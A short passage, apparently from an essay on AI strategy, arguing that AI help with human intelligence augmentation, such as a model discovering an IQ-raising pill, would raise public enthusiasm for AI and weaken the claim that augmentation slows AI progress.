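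But help from AI could undermine the argument that HIA would slow AI. If an AI company announced that its latest model had discovered a pill that raised IQ by 5 points, most people would see the discovery as evidence of what AI can do, and many would want the next model sooner. Opponents of AGI could fairly reply that an existing model had been enough to find the pill, but the company would still get most of the credit.
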